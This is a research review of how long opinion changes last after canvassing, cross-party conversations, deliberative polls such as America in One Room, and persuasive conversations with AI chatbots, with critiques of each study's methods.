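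The effects hardly faded between the surveys. The effect on support for the immigration policies fell from 0.11 after one week to 0.08 after four and a half months, so 73% of it remained. The drop is about the size of its standard error, so the effect may not have faded at all. But the first survey again came days after the conversation. If half of the effect had already gone by then, which is roughly what Coppock found for messages after ten days, only about 36% of the immediate effect would have been left at the end.

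### Whether the stories make the difference

The immigration experiment included a shorter conversation, about five minutes long, without the stories. Canvassers asked for the voter's view, corrected common misconceptions and gave their arguments. This version had no detectable effect in any of the surveys. Kalla and Broockman conclude that the non-judgmental exchange of stories was mainly responsible for the results.

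The version with stories was also twice as long, and the extra time with a friendly stranger might have had its own effect. Kalla and Broockman reply that filling the time with other material would have introduced another difference between the versions, and that in their second experiment a 10.5-minute version worked no better than a 7.7-minute one. But their estimate of that difference is imprecise, so it's weak evidence that length doesn't matter.

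The comparison also doesn't show whether stories make an effect last longer or only make it larger. The conversation without stories had no visible effect after a week, so the researchers could not measure any fading. Its arguments may have had no effect even on the doorstep, or they may have changed opinions only briefly.

In the experiment reported in *Listen for a change*, trained canvassers had ten-minute video conversations with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers surveyed participants immediately afterwards and again five weeks later. They independently varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgment. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy opinions, and both changes lasted. A Hebrew University news item about the experiment, *Does Listening Really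 Change Minds*, presents it as a challenge to the common assumption that good listening makes people easier to persuade.

The earlier canvassing combined listening with stories, and the stories now seem to have produced most of the effect. Who tells them probably matters less. In Kalla and Broockman's second experiment, showing voters a video of a transgender woman's experience, with no stories from the canvasser or the voter, had about the same effect as the full conversation. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice* (2023), Kalla and Broockman separate three kinds of storytelling and find support for "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone from the group in question.

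An organiser who wants balanced deliberation can't use this technique unchanged. Kalla and Broockman chose stories partly because stories are harder to argue against than claims, and people listen to them less critically. One participant's moving story might therefore shift a small group's opinions for months without anyone weighing the other side.

### Conversations across party lines

Studies of conversations between Democrats and Republicans mostly measure affective polarisation, the dislike that supporters of one party feel for supporters of the other. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) had 478 people talk by video with a supporter of the other party for about twelve minutes about their idea of a perfect day. Only participants in the treatment group knew their partner's party.

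Immediately after the conversation, people who knew their partner supported the other party rated that party's voters 9 degrees warmer on a feeling thermometer (0.34 standard deviations) than people who didn't know. That was enough to undo two decades of growing dislike. After three months, the estimated effect was −0.02 standard deviations, which is essentially zero.

A second experiment with 338 people tested other conversation topics but had no later survey. Talking about a perfect day again increased warmth, by 0.41 standard deviations. Conversations about what people liked in their own party, or disliked in the other, had no significant effect on warmth.

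*Talking Across the Aisle* (Braghieri, Schwardmann and Tripodi, 2026) reports a different result on durability. Democrats and Republicans discussed policy-relevant facts by video. Their affective polarisation fell and was still lower three months later, in a survey disguised so that participants would not connect it with the experiment. Participants did not trust the other side's knowledge and learned little from it, but they enjoyed the conversations more than they had expected. Those who were more emotionally engaged also became less hostile.

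The two experiments used the same medium and the same interval, so neither can explain why their results differed. Santoro and Broockman had predicted that their effect would fade, because a chat between laypeople requires little hard thinking and participants then return to the surroundings that made them hostile. Working through factual questions with an opponent takes more effort, which might explain why the effect in the other experiment lasted. But participants in both experiments returned to the same kind of political environment, and neither experiment varied the amount of effort, so the samples or the control groups might equally explain the difference.

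In 2019, the political scientists Levendusky and Stecula brought over 500 people together in person around Philadelphia. They report in The Fulcrum's *Reducing hostility with cross party conversations* that hostility fell by almost 20%. Participants first read an article about how much the parties agree, while the comparison groups read and discussed something non-political, so the conversation may not account for the whole drop. Santoro and Broockman cite the effect as lasting at least a week.

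In the *Q&A with Members Series* from EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments, four political scientists describe workshops meant to reduce hostility between the parties. The effects on attitudes shrank somewhat over time, but an effect on behaviour lasted more than six months, through the start of the pandemic and a bitter presidential election. The political scientists conclude that people may not need to talk directly to the other side to change their minds.

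A larger experiment with a later survey used a chatbot in place of one of the two people. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Americans discuss a political issue of their choice with the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in up to four exchanges. The chatbot spoke as a member of the participant's own party or of the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. In the comparison group, it spoke as a member of the participant's own party and agreed. At least four weeks later, 1,627 participants took the later survey.

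A chatbot from the other party that agreed with the participant reduced affective polarisation by 5.3 points on the day. At the follow-up, the estimated reduction was 1.2 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. The uncertainty around that estimate ranges from a small increase to a reduction of about 3.4 points, so more than half of the original effect could have lasted.

Changes in beliefs about where the parties stand lasted better. People who talked with a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them came to see their party as further from their own position, and 73% of that effect remained. It was the only effect that stayed significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Participants' own positions on the issue did not change on average, either that day or later.

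These conversations are between a person and a machine, so they provide little evidence about whether effects last when the partner is human. They suggest that people can retain what they learn about a group, such as that its members disagree among themselves, even when their feelings about it return to where they were.

### Small groups that discuss a policy

A developer's session would probably look more like a discussion group than a doorstep visit, but few studies of such groups surveyed participants again later. Kulha, Leino and Setälä, in *Inducing lasting changes in climate attitudes and policy support*, describe a Finnish experiment from October 2023 designed to fill this gap. Participants discussed Finland's climate targets under one of three sets of norms, which emphasised good justifications, mutual understanding, or fair consideration of everyone whose interests were affected.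 About 80 people were assigned to each set, and they answered surveys before the discussion, right after it and a month later. A control group answered the two later surveys without any discussion.

This design can distinguish lasting changes from fading ones, but the conference abstract reports no results. The groups are also too small to detect modest differences between the norms. With 80 people in each group, a comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, which is several times the effect of a deep canvass. Comparing all 240 participants together with the control group would be more informative about durability.

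In *Reflecting on the boundaries of the demos*, Maier and Bächtiger (2024) asked 286 citizens in Germany whether foreigners who have lived there for at least five years should have the right to vote. One group read three arguments on each side. Another read the same arguments and then wrote replies to a short exchange of views. The researchers had scripted the exchange to look like comments from other participants, so no real discussion took place. The control group read a general text about voting.

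On a scale from 0 to 100, the people who wrote replies ended about 5 points less favourable than the control group, after adjustment for background characteristics. Without the adjustment, the gap was 3 points and might have been due to chance. Of those who started out sceptical, 37% became more so after writing replies, compared with 24% in the control group. People who wrote replies could also list about half an argument more, on average. Maier and Bächtiger call this a "clarification effect", meaning that people found out where they really stood and then held that view more firmly.

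The researchers measured opinions only right after the task, so their data can't show whether people clarified their views or only shifted them temporarily. People who discovered their real position should still hold it a month later and answer more consistently than before, whereas people who talked themselves into a stronger position while typing should drift back. Tabero, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Mechanisms of Deliberation and Opinion Change*, describe a British replication that adds live text discussion, which should at least separate the effect of other people from the effect of writing.

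*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment from Google DeepMind and MIT that did involve live discussion. In groups of three, 1,173 Americans discussed one of three policies by text: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. For seven minutes before the discussion, some participants talked to a chatbot that asked about their reasoning without offering a view, some wrote down their thoughts from fixed instructions, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The whole session took about 30 minutes.

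The discussions were better argued after the chatbot's questions, scoring 0.31 standard deviations higher on a quality index rated by an AI model. Total opinion change was practically the same everywhere. The figures below show the average change on a seven-point scale, regardless of direction.

| Before the discussion | Change before discussion | Total change by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from a chatbot | 0.42 | 0.73 |
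| Written reflection | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 0.24 | 0.79 |

Reflecting with the chatbot made some of the change happen earlier but did not add to it. During the discussion, people who had talked to the chatbot moved by 0.55 points and those who had watched the video by 0.70. The chatbot group's changes during reflection and discussion add up to 0.97 points, more than their overall change of 0.73 from start to finish. Some of them must therefore have moved one way while reflecting and back again while talking, within half an hour.

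The video group also moved by 0.24 points before the discussion, although the video was unrelated to the policy. About one person in six gave a different answer the second time. That movement is probably mostly noise, and because every group went on to a discussion, such noise can't be subtracted from the total change of about three quarters of a point. Treating the whole change as the effect of deliberation would therefore overstate that effect.

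The opinions of people in the same group also became more similar, most of all after reflection with the chatbot. Li and colleagues ran no later survey, so it's unknown whether the agreement lasted after the groups ended.

### Policy opinions and feelings about people

It would be convenient if one kind of opinion reliably outlasted another. The table compares the experiments that measured an effect at least twice.

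| What changed | First effect | Later effect | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for immigration policies (Kalla and Broockman) | 0.11 SD at 1 week | 0.08 SD at about 4.5 months | 73% |
| Prejudice against immigrants (Kalla and Broockman) | 0.07 SD at 1 week | 0.05 SD at about 4.5 months | 71% |
| Warmth towards the other party (Santoro and Broockman) | 0.34 SD at once | −0.02 SD at 3 months | none |
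| Gap in warmth between the parties (Kim and colleagues) | −5.3 points at once | −1.2 points after 4 weeks or more | 23% |
| Perceived distance from own party (Kim and colleagues) | 5.4 points at once | 3.9 points after 4 weeks or more | 73% |

The immigration experiment is the fairest comparison, because the same people answered questions about both policy and prejudice in the same surveys. Changes in the two lasted equally well. The less durable effects were on feelings about the rival party, though Braghieri and colleagues found a reduction in dislike that lasted three months. Changes in feelings therefore don't seem to fade faster than changes in policy opinions in general. Partisan dislike may return quickly because news and campaigns renew it every day, but the effects of the immigration experiment lasted even though politicians were loudly attacking immigrants in the autumn of 2018,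 when Kalla and Broockman's canvassers were at work.

The evidence on policy opinions is also narrow, because it comes from conversations in which a canvasser argued for one side. The cross-party conversations barely changed policy opinions, so there is no policy effect to track over time. The group discussions may have changed them, but have no published follow-up among the studies reviewed here. Researchers have largely not measured how long changes in policy opinion last after an hour of balanced discussion.

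### Reasoning, topic and later counter-arguments

Active reasoning is the most popular explanation for lasting effects and the least tested one. Broockman and Kalla designed their conversations around the theory that effortful thinking makes opinions last, but they say they can't be certain it was responsible. In the immigration experiment, voters who had the conversation without stories also had to state their view and consider the reasons on each side, yet no effect was visible a week later. This is weak evidence against the explanation. Thinking aloud for a few minutes is evidently not enough, though it may still help a change last once something has moved a person's opinion.

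The topic could matter because people have firmer views on familiar subjects. Many Miami voters apparently didn't know the word "transgender", and the effect there was nearly twice as large as the one on immigration, which Americans had been arguing about for years. But the canvassers' experience also differed. When Kalla and Broockman studied conversations about transgender people again, with less practised organisations, the effect was about half the size of the one in Miami. Familiarity might limit how much people change their views without affecting how long the change lasts. For cross-party conversations, *The role of topic choice in cross-partisan conversations* notes that findings conflict even on whether it works better to confront disagreement or avoid it.

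The canvassing effects seem to last even when people hear from the other side. At six weeks, Broockman and Kalla showed everyone an advertisement attacking laws like Miami's. Support fell in both groups, but the gap between them stayed at about 0.4 points. By three months, the advertisement's effect had gone and most of the gap remained. Kalla and Broockman also showed a hostile advertisement in their two later experiments on transgender people and got the same result. The immigration effect lasted through a midterm campaign in which Donald Trump repeatedly warned of a caravan of migrants.

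This effect was much more durable than that of the health-care articles described earlier, which a single opposing article could reverse. The Miami voters had already seen both sides' arguments on the canvasser's phone, which may have prepared them for the advertisement. The effect may also have lasted because they had told the canvasser about a time when others judged them, and an attack on a law gave them no reason to take that back. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to vary what people hear in the session and then randomly assign what they hear in the weeks afterwards.

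## Follow-up surveys after deliberative polls and citizens' panels

Some follow-up evidence exists on balanced group discussion, but it comes from events much longer than an hour. Deliberative polls bring people together for a weekend, and a few organisers have surveyed participants again two months to a year later. Citizens' panels give a smaller group several days on one subject, and some of their organisers have done the same.

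### A weekend in Dallas

The best-documented case is America in One Room, held in Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019 and reported in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024). The research organisation NORC recruited 523 registered voters to attend and another 844 as a control group. Participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in fixed groups of about 13, and put questions to experts in larger sessions. They rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before the event and again at the end. The control group answered essentially the same questionnaires over the same period.

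The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans were at opposite ends of the scale before the event, and most members of each party who took a side leaned towards their own party's end. The two parties' average ratings moved closer together over the weekend on 20 of the 26. Averages can converge even when one party moves away from the middle. If Republicans went from 8 to 5 and Democrats from 2 to 1, the distance between them would shrink from 6 points to 4.

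Immediately after deliberation, support shifted by as much as 40 percentage points among Republicans on the most hardline immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report these results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*

Selecting proposals because people gave extreme answers to them can produce regression to the mean. This is unlikely to explain most of the shift in opinion, because the control group's answers to the same questions hardly changed.

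### Policy views ten months later

To follow people over time, the researchers combined the 26 ratings into a policy-based score. They reversed the scale where necessary, so that 0 always meant the most liberal answer and 10 the most conservative, then averaged each person's ratings. A rating of 10 for a proposal that Democrats favour, for example, became a 0. In July 2020, ten months after the event, 491 of the 523 participants answered the policy questions again. The averages below come from *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, and the last column shows how much of the participants' movement remained, before any comparison with the control group.

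| Subject | Before | Right after | Ten months later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | none |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

The overall score understates how much participants' opinions changed over the weekend, because much of the change cancels out in an average. Participants moved right on the economy and left on everything else, and conservatives tended to move left while liberals moved right. The same canceling affects the later figures, so the 33% that remained is a share of a small net change.

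The reversion was largest in absolute terms on immigration and foreign policy, where people had moved furthest. Health looks like an exception, because almost all of the change remained. But July 2020 was a few months into the pandemic, which could have changed anyone's views on health policy, whether or not they had been to Dallas. Feelings towards the other party followed a similar pattern, warming over the weekend and then cooling, much as they did after the twelve-minute video conversations that Santoro and Broockman studied.

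Two accounts from Stanford differ on whether any effect remained relative to the control group. Fishkin and colleagues write that the long-term effects "appear to wash out" in that comparison. *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, describes the remaining difference as small but still significant.

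The researchers' own description is more reliable than the summary, since they ran the comparison. The summary may have drawn on the significance tests in the article's main results table, which show a significant difference of 0.09 points after ten months. Those tests compare the participants with their own earlier answers, not with the control group.

The participants' remaining change of 0.09 points has a standard error of 0.035. About 776 people in the control group also answered in July 2020, and if their answers varied as much as the participants' did, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of roughly 0.045. If the control group had not moved at all, the difference would be 0.09, which is right at the usual threshold for significance. A shift of 0.02 points to the left in the control group would put the difference below that threshold.

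The data are too imprecise to show that the changes "washed out" completely. With a standard error of 0.045, even an estimate of exactly zero would be compatible with a lasting effect of up to 0.09 points, a third of the original change. Immigration is the issue on which a change most likely lasted. Participants were still 0.33 points to the left of where they had started, and chance would be a reasonable explanation only if the control group had moved about 0.2 points the same way.

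### A 28-point lead for Biden

The researchers surveyed both groups again in October 2020, shortly before the presidential election. They asked how people intended to vote instead of repeating the policy questions. Among the participants, 59.5% chose Joe Biden and 31.3% Donald Trump, a gap of 28.2 points. In the control group the figures were 44.6% and 40.8%, a gap of 3.8 points, close to the actual result.

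If the weekend caused that difference, it affected people's votes far more than their opinions, and did so a year later. Political scientists usually expect the reverse, because party loyalty keeps votes stable while views on particular policies shift. The first thing to check is therefore whether the two groups were alike before the weekend.

The participants and the control group already differed before the weekend in Dallas. The future participants were 0.33 points to the left of the control group on the policy-based score, which is more than the 0.27 points by which the weekend moved them. They were also less likely to be white or to own their homes. The share whose education had stopped at high school or earlier was 11 percentage points lower than among the controls, and the share of Republicans was about 5 points lower.

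Differences of this size would be very unusual if the researchers had randomly assigned a single pool of willing people to the two groups. Both groups came from the same large, representative panel, but control group members had to fill in a questionnaire, while the others had to spend a long weekend talking politics with strangers. People who agree to such a weekend may differ from those who decline in ways that also affect their votes.

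Fishkin and colleagues show that uneven dropout did not create the gap. In October 2020, 89% of participants and 84% of controls were still answering, and the two groups differed by about as much as they had at the start. However, this also means that the original differences remained just before the election.

They also tried to adjust for those differences with a statistical model. They used the control group to work out how well people's characteristics in 2019, including age, education, party, policy-based score, and opinions of Biden and Trump, predicted a vote for Biden in 2020. They then applied the model to the participants. The predictions were about right for most of them, but participants who had started slightly left of centre, with scores between 3 and 5, were more likely to favour Biden than the model predicted, especially if they had no college degree.

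This is better evidence of an effect than the raw gap, but it suggests a much narrower effect. The event seems to have influenced a moderate and fairly disengaged minority, while the rest voted about as one would have expected of such people anyway. The model can adjust only for what the researchers measured, and they did not measure willingness to spend a weekend in Dallas. They did find, however, that before the event the two groups were about equally likely to think that people who disagreed with them had good reasons. The groups also did not differ significantly on five of seven questions about general political knowledge.

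The researchers also ruled out the possibility that the pandemic had turned participants against the Trump administration more than it had turned other people. Participants and controls who had started with similar policy views rated the federal response to the pandemic similarly.

### The "civic awakening" explanation

Fishkin and colleagues propose that the weekend caused a "civic awakening", which would explain how votes could change even though policy views had reverted. They suggest that deliberation made people more engaged as citizens, and that this engagement lasted longer than the changes in opinion. In the later surveys, participants were more likely than the controls to follow the election campaign closely and to think they had political opinions worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which parties controlled the House and the Senate. This difference in knowledge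 was absent right after the event but had appeared by the following July, so participants had apparently learned it on their own.

The researchers tested the idea with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate step. The method multiplies the event's effect on the intermediate step by that step's effect on the outcome. For example, if attending the event makes people 20 percentage points more likely to follow the campaign, and following the campaign makes a person 10 points more likely to vote, then the event increases voting through this step by 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, or 2 points.

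| Intermediate step | Effect on voting at all | Effect on voting for Biden |
|---|---|---|
| Following the campaign | 2.5 points | 0.1 (not significant) |
| Having opinions worth listening to | 1.2 points | 0.4 (not significant) |
| General political knowledge | 0.9 points | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Moving left during the weekend | −0.1 (not significant) | 1.8 points |

The evidence for higher turnout fits the theory fairly well. About 91% of participants and 86% of controls intended to vote for one of the two main candidates, and each of the three signs of engagement seems to account for some of that difference. The results were similar when the researchers used official records to confirm who had voted.

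In the pre-election survey, none of the three signs of engagement had a significant effect on voting for Biden, though after the election following the campaign did, by 0.9 points. The only clear path to a Biden vote ran through the change in participants' policy scores over the weekend. This change measures the direction in which people moved, but the researchers treat it as a measure of how deeply they deliberated and so count it as part of the awakening. A participant who thought hard would still score below zero if they moved right, or zero if they didn't move. The analysis found that people who moved left in September 2019 were more likely to vote for Biden in 2020, which one could expect without any awakening.

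The effect through that path is also small, at 1.8 points. Among people who named one of the two main candidates, 65% of participants and 52% of controls chose Biden, so the effect explains about a seventh of the 13-point difference. It was larger, at about 5 points, among participants who had started slightly left of centre. The starting differences between the groups must account for some of the remaining gap, but nobody can say how much without knowing how the participants would have voted if they had stayed at home.

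Mediation analysis also depends on an assumption that the design can't guarantee. The assumption has two parts:

- Once the analysis adjusts for people's starting characteristics, it must be as good as random who attended the event.
- Once it also adjusts for attendance, nothing unmeasured may influence both the intermediate step and the vote.

The way the groups were recruited puts the first part in doubt. The second would be doubtful even in a perfect experiment, because researchers can assign people to attend an event but not to follow a campaign. Someone with a growing interest in politics will probably follow the campaign and vote, even if following it doesn't cause them to vote. Similarly, a participant who was already drifting towards the Democrats in 2019 might have moved left in Dallas and later voted for Biden for the same reason.

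As further evidence, the researchers report that participants' votes matched their policy views more closely than the controls' votes did. The match was closest with the views participants held in July 2020, ten months after the event, which the researchers take as a sign that people were increasingly voting in line with their opinions. However, the three estimates behind this trend (0.92 for views before the event, 0.78 right after and 1.08 ten months after) have standard errors of between 0.3 and 0.45, so the increase could easily be noise.

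### A climate event where the control group moved

The same research team repeated the exercise online in 2021, covering only climate and energy. The 962 participants met by video in 104 small groups. Software moderated the discussions by keeping a queue of speakers, limiting each turn to 45 seconds, prompting quiet members to talk, and asking the group to vote on when to move on. The control group had 661 or 671 members (the published counts differ). Participants answered 72 policy questions before and after the event, and their average answers changed significantly on 66 of them, nearly always towards doing more about climate change.

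The researchers built another policy-based score, this time from 27 questions, on which 0 is the most favourable to climate action and 10 the least. They surveyed both groups again in October 2022, about a year after the event and shortly before the midterm elections. The scores below cover only the 845 participants and 574 controls who completed all three surveys, so the immediate and later effects are measured in the same people.

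| | Before | Right after | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3.74 | 3.30 | 3.75 |
| Control group | 3.97 | 3.98 | 4.29 |
| Effect of the event | – | −0.45 | −0.31 |

Relative to the control group, participants retained 69% of their initial shift in favour of climate action a year later (0.31 of 0.45 points). Their own scores had moved 0.44 points in favour and then returned to where they started, but the control group became 0.32 points less favourable over the same year.

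Dallas showed the opposite pattern. Participants there seemed to have kept a third of their change, but even that disappeared when they were compared with the control group. Both cases show that a follow-up without a control group can be misleading over a period as long as a year, because public opinion itself may move as much in that time as the event moved the participants.

The 69% figure assumes that participants would have drifted as far as the controls did if they had never deliberated. That is plausible but uncertain, because the climate event had the same recruitment problem as Dallas. Of the 7,980 people in NORC's invited group who completed the first survey, 1,021 attended at least two of the online sessions. If people who make time for several sessions on climate policy hold firmer views on it than other people do, they might have drifted less even without deliberating.

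The climate event also provides a second test of the civic awakening. If deliberation makes people more engaged, participants should have been keener to vote a year later. In October 2022, 77% of them intended to vote, compared with 75% of the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A midterm election is less exciting than Biden against Trump, and a series of video sessions may engage people less than a weekend in a hotel, but the event still did not show the effect that the theory most directly predicts.

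The researchers did find that the more important participants considered climate change, the more likely they were to want Democrats to control Congress. In the control group, the two were almost unrelated. Among people who cared most about climate change, participants were about 10% more likely than controls to favour the Democrats, but among those who thought it unimportant, participants were 23% less likely to do so. The groups did not differ in this way on crime or the state of democracy, which had not been on the agenda.

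This result could occur without any change in average opinion. People on both sides seem to have sorted themselves more consistently. But the researchers measured both the importance people gave the issue and their preference for Congress in the same survey, a year after the event. The event may have changed which people called climate important, so participants and controls who gave the same answer to that question may not be comparable.

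### Election rules after three months

A later online event in the series covered how the United States runs its elections. More than 500 people deliberated for a weekend or the equivalent, and they and a control group answered another survey about three months later. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up study reports the results as percentages in favour or against. The shares in the last column are again for participants only.

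| Question | Before | Right after | Three months later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions on release | 50 | 65 | 58 | 53% |
| Oppose letting party representatives challenge voters and vote counts | 49 | 72 | 59 | 43% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44 | 53 | 49 | 56% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots in every election | 57 | 64 | 64 | 100% |
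| Make states' chief election officers non-partisan | 49 | 54 | 54 | 100% |
| "I have opinions about politics that are worth listening to" | 65 | 75 | 74 | 90% |

Support for the first proposal rose by 15 points and was still 8 points above its starting level after three months, so about 53% of the change remained. Support among Republicans rose more, from 35% to 57%, and 13 of those 22 points remained.

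The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab states that all the lasting policy changes it reports were significant compared with the control group, but it gives no figures for that group. Each percentage point of later change in the control group would alter the retained share on voting rights by about 7 percentage points. If the control group's support had stayed at 50% at first and then risen to 52% by the follow-up, the retained share would be 6/15, or 40%. If it had instead fallen to 48%, the share would be 67%.

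A more serious reason to treat these numbers as an upper estimate is that the study reports only proposals on which the change was still significant after three months. A proposal on which support rose by 15 points and then fell all the way back would not appear. This selection raises the average retained share, even if every individual figure is correct. It affects the smallest changes most, because a 5-point rise has to last almost in full to remain significant. This may be why ballot audits and non-partisan officials show 100% retention.

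With those reservations, the results look much better than the ones from Dallas. The obvious difference is that three months had passed instead of ten. The subject could also matter. Few Americans have spent years arguing about how chief election officers are appointed, so participants may have had weaker old opinions to return to. The Lab suggests that people find common ground more easily on the basic rules of democracy than on other matters. The two events differed in subject, interval, format and how the organisers chose which questions to report, so nobody can say which of these explains the better results.

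The last row gives some support to the idea of a civic awakening. Participants' belief that their own opinions deserve a hearing barely declined in three months, while about half of the change in their views on most of the larger proposals disappeared. Fishkin and colleagues found the same contrast in Dallas. People who hold their own in a well-run discussion may gain confidence that hostile news coverage does little to reduce, even though the coverage gives them new reasons to return to their old positions on immigration.

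### Older and smaller follow-ups

Other organisers surveyed their participants again two months after EuroPolis, a poll of citizens from across the European Union, three months after a Danish poll on whether to adopt the euro, and a year after a local poll in the Hungarian town of Kaposvár. A 2024 event for young people is another example. Because these events differed in country, subject and length as well as in follow-up interval, a decay curve drawn through their results would mix the effects of all those differences. The European and Danish polls also took place shortly before a vote on related matters, so their later surveys measured the combined effect of the deliberation and a campaign.

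The most informative of the smaller cases is a 2012 citizens' panel in Edmonton, Canada. Its members met for six days, about twice as long as the participants in Dallas. Six months later, changes had lasted in two of the five domains that the researchers tracked. With 56 panellists, the study had a good chance of detecting only fairly large changes, of around 0.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller lasting changes in the other three domains.

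In 2015, two and a half years after the Edmonton panel, researchers compared its members with 405 other residents. The panellists talked about politics more and did more voluntary work in the community, which the researchers attribute to the panel. They also took part in more boycotts and were more interested in politics, but the researchers think this may only reflect the kind of person who joins a panel. It is hard to see why self-selection would explain these last two differences but not the first two. As in Dallas, the lasting effects on engagement are the most encouraging results, but also the ones most easily explained by who was recruited.

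All these follow-ups report averages. In a deliberative poll on energy, about 30% of individual participants changed their views while the averages hardly moved.

Researchers can detect such movement by comparing the order of participants' ratings before and after. If four participants first rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8 and later rate it 3, 5, 7 and 9, the average rises but their order stays the same. If they later rate it 8, 6, 4 and 2 instead, their order reverses even though the average is unchanged. A statistic called Kendall's tau measures how far the order is preserved. It is 1 when the order stays the same and falls as people change places, reaching −1 for a complete reversal.

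A low tau does not prove that people changed their minds for good reasons, or that they changed them at all. If each person had an 18% chance of giving an answer that differed from their usual view, about 30% would switch sides between two yes-or-no surveys even without deliberation. To interpret a 30% switching rate, a researcher needs to know how many people in a control group also switched. A later survey would help as well, because random errors should not persist. Someone who moved from opposing to supporting a proposal and still supports it six months later probably did not switch by mistake.

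### From a weekend to an hour

The evidence that opinions formed in an hour fade faster than those formed over a whole weekend is weaker than it looks. None of the events assigned people to sessions of different lengths and then followed them up. Comparing across studies doesn't help much either. The ten-minute conversations about immigration in Kalla and Broockman's experiment kept most of their effect from the first week to the fifth month, while a weekend in Dallas had little or no remaining effect on most subjects after ten months. But canvassers argue for one side, and nobody measured the immediate effect of their conversations.

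The weekend in Dallas also left little time for each proposal. If each of the five subjects had one 90-minute discussion and one 90-minute session with experts, participants spent about 15 hours on 47 proposals, or 19 minutes on each. A developer who gives an hour to a single question, such as whether a chatbot should argue for any political position on request, allows more time than that, but one who tries to cover ten questions in the hour allows only six minutes for each.

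An hour-long session can't reproduce the rest of the event. Participants in Dallas had briefing materials that advisers with opposing views had checked for balance, and they could question experts, eat together, think about an argument overnight and return to the same group the next morning. Any of these might help a change of opinion last. The organisers haven't tested how each one affects durability, so a developer who drops some of them to save time doesn't know whether opinion changes will fade sooner as a result.

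How long opinion changes last may depend more on the subject of the deliberation than on its length. The Dallas deliberation concentrated on the most polarised questions in American politics, and participants then went home to a presidential campaign fought over them. Parties have so far taken less clear positions on how an AI system should behave, so party loyalty is less likely to return people to their earlier views. New opinions about AI could therefore last longer, or they could equally change with the next news story because people have no settled view.

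Fishkin and colleagues argue that reversion doesn't matter when the purpose is to consult the public, but it affects what a developer can assume about the participants afterwards. The same uncertainty applies to Meta's Community Forums, which use the deliberative poll format for questions about AI. On the available evidence, a developer should expect at most about half of the average opinion change to remain after three months, since that figure comes from proposals chosen because the changes on them had lasted. Only two longer-term estimates account for a control group. In Dallas, roughly none of the effect remained after ten months, while 69% of the climate event's effect remained after a year. Any forecast of how long changes last after an hour-long session on a new subject would be a guess.

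## Conversations with AI systems, measured again weeks or months later

Experiments with chatbots avoid two weaknesses of the canvassing and polling studies. The conversation takes place inside an online survey, so researchers can measure opinions as soon as it ends, and software can assign participants at random. Most of these experiments test persuasion rather than balanced discussion, and only a few research teams have surveyed their participants again later. Their results differ on how much of the effect lasts.

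### Ten months after a 14-minute conversation

The longest follow-up comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which people rated one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100 and then discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it. The partner was either an AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, or a human. The human partners ranged from members of the public to world-champion debaters and professional canvassers. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

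In September 2026 the researchers invited all participants to rate the same proposals again. In the three experiments on policy opinions, 2,782 people did so, about two thirds of the original participants. Five to ten months had passed since their conversations, with a median of ten. The figures below are percentage points of agreement relative to the control group, with 95% intervals in brackets.

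| Persuader | Right after | 5–10 months later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

Both columns cover the same conversations, as Coppock recommends. People who had talked to an AI were as likely to return for the follow-up as those who had talked to a human, and the AI's advantage remained when the researchers corrected for uneven dropout. They hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, but they reused the statistical models they had registered for the original experiments, which gave them less freedom to choose an analysis that favored their findings.

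Most, but probably not all, of the AI's effect had disappeared. Politeness towards the researchers is unlikely to explain what remained after so long. The 14% is uncertain, since dividing the ends of the interval by 12.9 gives a range from about 3% to 26%.

The effect of human persuaders may have faded at the same rate as the AI's, so these results do not show that opinion changes last longer when they come from an AI. The same calculation for human persuaders gives a range from −15% to 26%, which includes the AI's 14%. If 14% of the human effect had remained, it would have been about one point, which is consistent with the data. The AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive at the follow-up, but its initial effect was much larger.

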